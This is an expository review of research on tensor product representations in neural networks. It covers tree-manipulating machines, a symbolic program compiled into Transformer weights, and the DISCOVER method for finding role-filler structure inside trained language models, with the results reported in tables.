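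Such a blend is not a proper tree, but it makes learning possible. A training algorithm can change a weight from 0.6 to 0.61 and test whether the final tree gets closer to the right answer, which it couldn't do with an all-or-nothing choice. As in Gradient Symbolic Computation, the blends fade as the system settles. By the end of training, the controller puts nearly all the weight on one operation and one tree at each step, though nothing in the training explicitly requires this. A person can then read the sequence as a program. In one 28-step example, the machine had to insert "was" and "by" to make a passive sentence, although it has no operation for inserting words. It learned to take a nonexistent branch, which gives an empty tree, and then to join two empty trees under the new word.

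Soulos and colleagues tested compositional generalization, the handling of new combinations of familiar parts, on four artificial tasks with 10,000 training examples each. Three tasks convert between English sentences and logical formulas. In the fourth, a code at the root of a tree gives a path of one to four left or right turns, and the model must return the branch at the end of that path. One test used adjectives absent from training, and another used longer strings of adjectives and new tree positions. The baselines were a Transformer, an LSTM (an older network for sequences) and a version of each adapted to trees. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

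| Task | New words: tree machine | New words: best baseline | New structures: tree machine | New structures: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentence and logical form | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Passive sentence and logical form | 100 | 0 | 100 | 19 |
| Active or passive sentence to logical form | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Follow a coded path | 94 | 66 | 93 | 74 |

The baselines scored 99 or 100 percent on examples like those in training, so they had learned the tasks but couldn't generalize to different kinds of examples. The two tree-based baselines did little better than the others, so the researchers credited the operations on trees more than the encoding of trees.

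When the machine had to learn its matrices instead of receiving them, it still scored 99 percent with new words but only 35 percent with new structures. When the researchers forced it to make discrete choices during training, its accuracy fell below 10 percent even on familiar examples. The advantage with new structures therefore depends on operations that the designer supplied. The tasks were also ones that a short program of those operations can solve, which is rarely guaranteed for real language.

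The machine also required its input and output to be trees with the same vocabulary, and its size grew exponentially with tree depth. Smolensky had conceded this growth in 1990. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), which promotes a rival encoding, repeats Gary Marcus's estimate that a structure with five levels of embedding would take about ten million units. It concludes that the tensor product gets the algebra right but needs too many units to be practical.

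### The sparse version

In 2024 Soulos and colleagues made this more efficient by storing only the occupied positions of a tree, each as a number with a vector attached. The root is 1, its left child is 2 and its right child is 3. The left and right children of 2 are 4 and 6, and those of 3 are 5 and 7. To take the right branch, the machine keeps the odd numbers above 1, halves them and rounds down. In the example, VP moves from 3 to 1, "chase" from 5 to 2 and "cats" from 7 to 3. This gives the same result as before without using a matrix. The representation is still mathematically a TPR, with certain restrictions.

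On the task with active sentences, the new machine needed 1 million parameters instead of 72 million and ran about 13 times as fast. Most of the reduction in parameters came from using a form of attention instead of the layer that compressed trees for the controller. Memory use fell only from 12.3 to 9.7 gigabytes, because blending gradually fills the empty positions. Keeping just the 1,024 largest entries of each tree reduced memory use to 1.8 gigabytes, but accuracy on new structures fell from 100 to 95 percent.

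The sparse machine can also process plain sequences by treating each word as a one-node tree and joining the nodes step by step. It could therefore be tested on SCAN, a standard set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The comparison included NQG, a hybrid system in which a network learns an explicit grammar. Scores are percentages from the best of five runs, a generous way to report models whose results vary between runs.

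| SCAN test | Sparse tree machine | Transformer | NQG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words absent from training | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer sequences | 75 | 7 | 100 |
| A pattern withheld from training | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Familiar words in maximally different combinations | 3 | 2 | 100 |

The 75 percent score on longer sequences depended on a parser written for the task, which supplied the tree structure of the correct outputs during training. Without the parser, the score was 6 percent. The result in the last row is the most problematic for the unified approach, because recombining familiar words is close to what compositional generalization means, and the hybrid system did it perfectly.

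Results outside SCAN were also mixed. On a task that translates programs from one language to another, the machine saw only the variable names x and y in training. When z replaced x, it got 61 percent right, compared with 3 percent for the Transformers. On GeoQuery, a set of real English questions to turn into database queries, the machine scored 73 percent on ordinary test items and the standard Transformer scored 88 percent. On questions that followed a template withheld from training, the machine scored 20 percent and the Transformer 79 percent. Soulos and colleagues noted that GeoQuery has only about 500 training examples, perhaps too few to reveal the underlying structure. They also acknowledged that the machine's controller is a Transformer and can fail to generalize in the same way as other Transformers. All the models were small and learned each task from scratch, so the results provide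 little evidence about large pretrained models.

### The Transformer Production Framework

By 2024 large language models were handling many symbolic tasks without built-in roles, which critics of neural networks had long considered impossible. To explain how a Transformer could do this, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a symbolic program and compiled it into a Transformer's weights, with no training. Their paper, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in November 2025.

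Their main example is a prompt with one worked case, in which "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C". The prompt then gives "F G V J K L", and the network should continue with "J K L V F G". The letters mean nothing, so knowledge of English doesn't help. The network must infer that V is a separator, that the strings on either side swap places, and that the strings can be any length.

The program is a production system, a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. Many symbolic models of human thought have this form. The first rules label every symbol with its region of the prompt, its field (first string, separator or second string) and whether it begins that field. The remaining rules write the answer. First, they find that the worked answer begins with the second string. They then find where the second string begins in the new question and copy J, followed by K and L. At the end of the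 string, they return to the worked answer to find which field comes next.

Each rule becomes one layer of the network. A symbol's labels form a TPR, with variables such as "region" as roles and their values as fillers. The query expresses the rule's condition, and the value vector carries out its action. For example, the query for J specifies three labels: new question, second string, beginning of field. Each symbol's score is the fraction of these labels it matches, so J scores 3/3 and K, which does not begin the field, scores 2/3. Standard attention would mix in some of K, but the modified network accepts only perfect matches and takes the leftmost if there are several.

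The finished network completed all 4,000 test prompts correctly, including prompts with unfamiliar symbols, longer strings and more fields. Small Transformers trained on about 280,000 examples did well on familiar material but scored below 1 percent with symbols they had hardly seen in training. Of twelve language models tested in September and October 2024, the best, GPT-4, got 75 percent. Those models are now obsolete, and a program written for a task ought to beat them at it. The program also has restrictions, including that no symbol may occur in two fields of the same question. A formula with several pairs of brackets therefore needs a different kind of bracket for each pair.

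Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their programming language is Turing universal, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of instructions. Five rules are enough to reproduce an instruction. One changes the symbol and the machine's internal state, two handle moves to the left and right, one erases the marker at the old location, and one copies the new state to every cell. In a second construction, the table of instructions is part of the prompt, and the same five layers, repeated as often as necessary, can run any program. Unlike standard language models, both constructions let a cell look at later cells and let layers repeat until the work is finished.

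The proof concerns what a Transformer of this modified type could compute. Smolensky and colleagues stress in the journal version that it does not show that training would ever produce such a network. They left for later work the question of whether trained models contain anything similar.

The framework fits poorly with Smolensky's limitivism because its symbolic program is a complete and exact description of the network, which is implementation by Guarini's definition. Smolensky and colleagues write that finding these mechanisms in trained language models would be "a vindication of symbolic theory". But they predict that symbolic variables would explain only part of a trained model's activity, and they suggest a future Transformer in which one portion follows near-discrete rules and the rest learns freely.

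No developer of a leading 2026 model has disclosed using explicit TPRs, although most of these companies publish little about their architectures. Linear attention layers are the parts of large models most similar to TPRs. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-Next (2025) uses a design derived from the one Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed, but training determines its keys and values, and nobody assigns them roles such as "subject" or "left branch". Zhang and McCoy hypothesize that ordinary networks learn to represent information as TPRs without being designed to. If so, designers have less reason to build TPRs in.

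## Looking for tensor products inside trained networks, 2018 to 2026

In 1990, Smolensky considered the possibility that networks might one day come to use tensor products on their own. He thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for a network to learn how to represent language. Even if a network did learn this, he wrote, "we will still need to *explain* how the representation is done", and he expected that explanation to require the kind of analysis he had begun.

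Tom McCoy took up this suggestion. He studied linguistics at Yale and then cognitive science at Johns Hopkins, where Smolensky and the computational linguist Tal Linzen, now at New York University, supervised his doctorate. After a postdoc at Princeton, he returned to Yale in 2024 as an assistant professor of linguistics. He hypothesizes that ordinary networks learn tensor product representations (TPRs) on their own.

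### How DISCOVER works

McCoy and his collaborators test the hypothesis with a method they call DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". Suppose a network has learned to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a single vector, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their order, but a person looking at its numbers sees no pattern.

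The researcher begins by guessing the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters, but there are several plausible kinds of role.

| Kind of role | Q | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third |
| Right to left | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first and third from last | second and second from last | third and last |
| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and the end |
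| Bag of words | present | present | present |

Next, the researcher fits a TPR to the network's vectors. A training algorithm adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear transformation (which can stretch, rotate and shift the result) until the TPR for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for that list. The researcher then gives the decoder the TPR in place of the encoder's vector, with no further training. If the decoder still writes Z M Q, the TPR contains what the decoder needs. The score is the percentage of new lists for which the entire output is correct.

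A TPR is a restrictive formula that a network's encoding could easily violate, so a high score isn't guaranteed. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z, because the first-place Q and the second-place S cancel out.

### Recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, first tried the method on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The networks learned to copy, reverse, interleave (take digits alternately from the left and right ends) or sort lists of up to six digits. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the decoder gave the right output from a TPR.

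| Task | Left to right | Right to left | Bidirectional | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 |

The networks seem to have learned whatever information about position their task required. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, a bag of words did nearly as well as anything else.

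The method failed on a network that read and wrote lists in both directions. No kind of role fitted it, although the network copied only 83 percent of lists correctly and may have had no reliable encoding to find. Results were also weaker for English. McCoy and his co-authors examined four networks that turn sentences into vectors, and in most tests a bag of words approximated them about as well as structured roles did. They suspected that these networks could do well on their training tasks while largely ignoring sentence structure.

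*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to guess the roles. Its program assigns each word one of up to 50 roles and learns the assignments while it fits the TPR. The researchers applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, the set of artificial commands on which Soulos later tested his tree machine. The learned roles scored 95 percent, compared with 44 percent for the best hand-made roles. The researchers could also interpret many of the learned roles. One role belonged only to the word "and", and another appeared only in commands that contained "after", so the decoder could use them to determine how many subcommands there were and which came first.

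Soulos and his co-authors also edited single constituents, a procedure they called constituent surgery. For "jump opposite left", the network outputs two left turns and a jump. They took the encoder's vector for this command, subtracted the TPR's vector for "opposite" in its role, and added the vector for "around" in the same role. The decoder then gave the output for "jump around left", which alternates turns and jumps. Such edits usually worked even when the researchers made several in a row. This is a problem for Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a constituent of a TPR cannot cause anything because it isn't separately present. "Opposite" was spread over the whole vector, but replacing it still had the predicted effect on the output.

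### Large language models

In August 2026 McCoy and the same three colleagues reported much broader tests. They began with lists of letters again, now using four network designs, including two kinds of Transformer, and three tasks. They trained ten copies of each combination. Bidirectional roles scored above 99 percent on average in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception, at 97.3 percent, was a Transformer that had to reverse a list after compressing it into a single vector. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse in every case, although there were 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional roles, so the bidirectional roles did not fit well just because they had more numbers to adjust.

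Large language models are harder to test because they produce a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in every layer, but no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and his co-authors used the vector of the full stop, which can include information from everything before it. They studied seven models with public weights, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. They trained a decoder for each model to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then replaced the vector with a TPR. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object, the reconstructions were perfect for all seven models. For lists of three to five nouns, TPRs with bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' own vectors.

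Because a separate decoder read the vectors, this experiment could not show whether the language models use the structure. The researchers then studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences as passives, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the vectors for the part of the prompt that varied with TPRs, in all 25 layers, and let the model write its answer. The most successful TPRs treated each token's vector as a record of that token and all the earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". With these TPRs, average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own on any task, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

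They then made 31 kinds of edit to the model's vectors, and the edits had the intended effect 90.3 percent of the time on average. For example, they asked GPT-OSS to put the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. They subtracted "polite" in the role of object adjective and added it in the role of subject adjective. The model then answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective this way worked 98 percent of the time, and moving a whole relative clause worked 96 percent.

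Edits that replaced a word or number worked almost as well when the researchers changed only the vectors of the token being replaced. Edits that moved something to a new position worked much less often unless the researchers also changed the vectors of other tokens. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in the vectors of its own token, but to spread information about structure across the sentence.

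None of this rules out a simpler encoding, in which the model has a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of word and position. The vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would then have nothing in common. To test this, McCoy and his co-authors fitted new TPRs on lists without certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested them on lists with those combinations.

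If the network's vectors for different combinations were unrelated, the TPR would not help predict the missing ones. For a list with three unfamiliar combinations, the best strategy would be to put the three leftover letters into the three empty places at random, which succeeds one time in six. The TPRs did far better than random guessing for all seven language models and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, but not for its arithmetic task or for one of the small Transformers. Although the edits to arithmetic problems had worked well, there is no good evidence that GPT-OSS encodes those problems by systematically combining numbers with positions.

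### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who study the internals of networks often assume the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a network has a vector for each concept and represents a situation by adding the vectors of the concepts present. This assumption has been productive. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and when they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

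Word order is a problem for this hypothesis, because a plain sum of word vectors ignores it. Treating each combination of word and position as a separate concept would capture order, but 10,000 words and 20 positions would require 200,000 vectors. A TPR needs only 10,020 and uses the same vector for "cats" wherever the word appears.

Zhang and McCoy argue that TPRs can explain the success of four popular methods for interpreting networks. They fitted TPRs to networks that processed either sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" or lists of six numbers. They then calculated from the TPRs what each method should find.

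The simplest method is to test analogies. In many networks, the vector for the list 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, is close to the vector for 2 5 7. A TPR predicts this because the second and third lists differ only in their middle number, and replacing a middle 1 with 5 changes the vector for any list by the same amount. Another method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one fact from a vector, such as the subject of a sentence, just as unbinding reads out the filler of a role. Probes calculated from the TPRs did about as well as probes trained in the usual way, and did badly in the same places.

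A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang and McCoy constructed autoencoders with one feature for each filler-role pair. These accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the vectors on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders did. The last method, activation patching, copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. When Zhang and McCoy calculated the new vector with a TPR instead of copying it, the effects were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models.

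These derivations show that TPRs are sufficient to explain the four methods, but not that they are necessary. If every combination of number and position had its own unrelated vector, the vectors in the analogy would cancel in the same way. Tests on unfamiliar combinations are better evidence for TPRs, but Zhang and McCoy included only an exploratory one.

### The Othello probe

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, who have no ties to Smolensky, reported a related result in May 2026 in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They studied OthelloGPT, a small Transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The training data didn't describe the board, but earlier researchers had found that linear probes could recover the state of each square from the network's vectors. These probes use 192 separate vectors,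 one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (empty, own piece or opponent's piece).

Lee and his co-authors instead trained a probe with squares as roles and states as fillers. It matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy in identifying the states, with only 57.5 percent as many parameters. Linear probes compressed to the same size by a standard method reached only 85 percent, so the reduction came from the role-filler structure, not just from redundancy in the linear probes. The role vectors also partly reflected the layout of the board. For a typical square, about 60 percent of the squares with the most similar role vectors were its neighbours.

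Lee and colleagues are more cautious than McCoy about what this means. They say the linear probe vectors can be factored into squares and states, but they don't claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as a TPR.

### How strong is the evidence?

Apart from the role-learning program, all these methods depend on a person choosing the roles. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose them by hand. They wanted to find out how a network represents information, so they chose tasks in which it was fairly clear what information it had to represent. But a short symbolic program could perform any of those tasks perfectly, and most uses of language are less tidy. A good fit also doesn't show exactly which roles the network uses. Bidirectional roles can fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions, since they contain that information and more.

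The fits to full stops offer less support for the tree structures that linguists use. For complicated sentences, bidirectional word positions fitted much better than grammatical roles, which suggests that the full stop holds something closer to a string of words than a tree. By contrast, Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues found in 2019 that tree positions fitted BERT, an earlier Transformer, better than other hand-made roles did. The evidence from GPT-OSS is also more favourable to grammar. When the researchers edited its vectors during two of the sentence tasks, the edits usually worked if they respected the structure of the sentence and usually failed if they respected only word order.

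DISCOVER also can't show which binding method a network uses. Plate's circular convolution and the other major vector symbolic architectures are all TPRs followed by a linear transformation, so DISCOVER would fit any of them. McCoy and his co-authors reply that they care about what these schemes have in common, which is multiplying fillers by roles and adding the results.

They also don't explain how standard networks, which don't usually contain a tensor product operation, compute such vectors. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. Yang and colleagues partly answer this question in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They identified three stages in language models that complete abstract patterns. Early layers convert tokens into variables, middle layers predict the next variable in the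 pattern, and late layers look up the token that belongs to it.

A more puzzling problem is that networks often fail at compositional generalization, which compositional vectors ought to make easier. In experiments by Najoung Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. The tests with unfamiliar combinations don't contradict this, because those combinations were new to the TPR but not to the network. The researchers who ran those tests suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations it meets in training, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, there is still a reason to build TPRs into networks, because an operation such as "take the right branch" works on any filler.

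No outside group appears to have published a replication or direct critique of the August 2026 results, and only part of the code was public when the results came out. In the nearest independent test, *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found that probes could recover who did what to whom from the full vectors of three language models with about 98 percent accuracy. This confirms that the vectors contain the information, but not that it has the form of a TPR.

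### Approximate symbols

McCoy and his co-authors interpret their results as support for limitivism, Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. Their most interesting evidence comes from the complicated sentences. The separate decoder reconstructed 71 percent of these correctly from the full stop's vector in the middle layer of GPT-OSS. It reconstructed 96 percent correctly from a TPR fitted to those vectors, although it had been trained only on the model's own vectors.

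They argue that the model's vectors follow the TPR pattern imperfectly and that the decoder learned to rely on this pattern. A fitted TPR follows the pattern exactly, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes with it, much as someone who learned to read from bad handwriting might find print easier. On this view, the symbolic structure is real because the decoder depends on it, but the model implements it only approximately.

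This explanation is reasonable, but an implementationalist could also accept it. A symbolic program running on noisy hardware would produce imperfect vectors too, and cleaning them up would help a decoder. Limitivism makes the stronger claim that the exact laws of the system lie below the level of symbols. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that the departures from the TPR pattern help the network. McCoy and his co-authors suspect that the departures help networks combine strict rules with statistical judgement, but concede that they may be only noise. They also cite the failed edits in GPT-OSS as a sign that its symbols are inexact, but errors in the fitted TPRs could have caused some of those failures.

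The results also don't establish that human minds are symbolic. Griffiths, Lake, McCoy and colleagues point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that some of the best evidence for symbolic minds was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Modern networks can do similar things without built-in symbols, so these abilities alone are weaker evidence than they once seemed. But if DISCOVER's account of what such networks learn is right, their success is not evidence that a mind could work without symbols.
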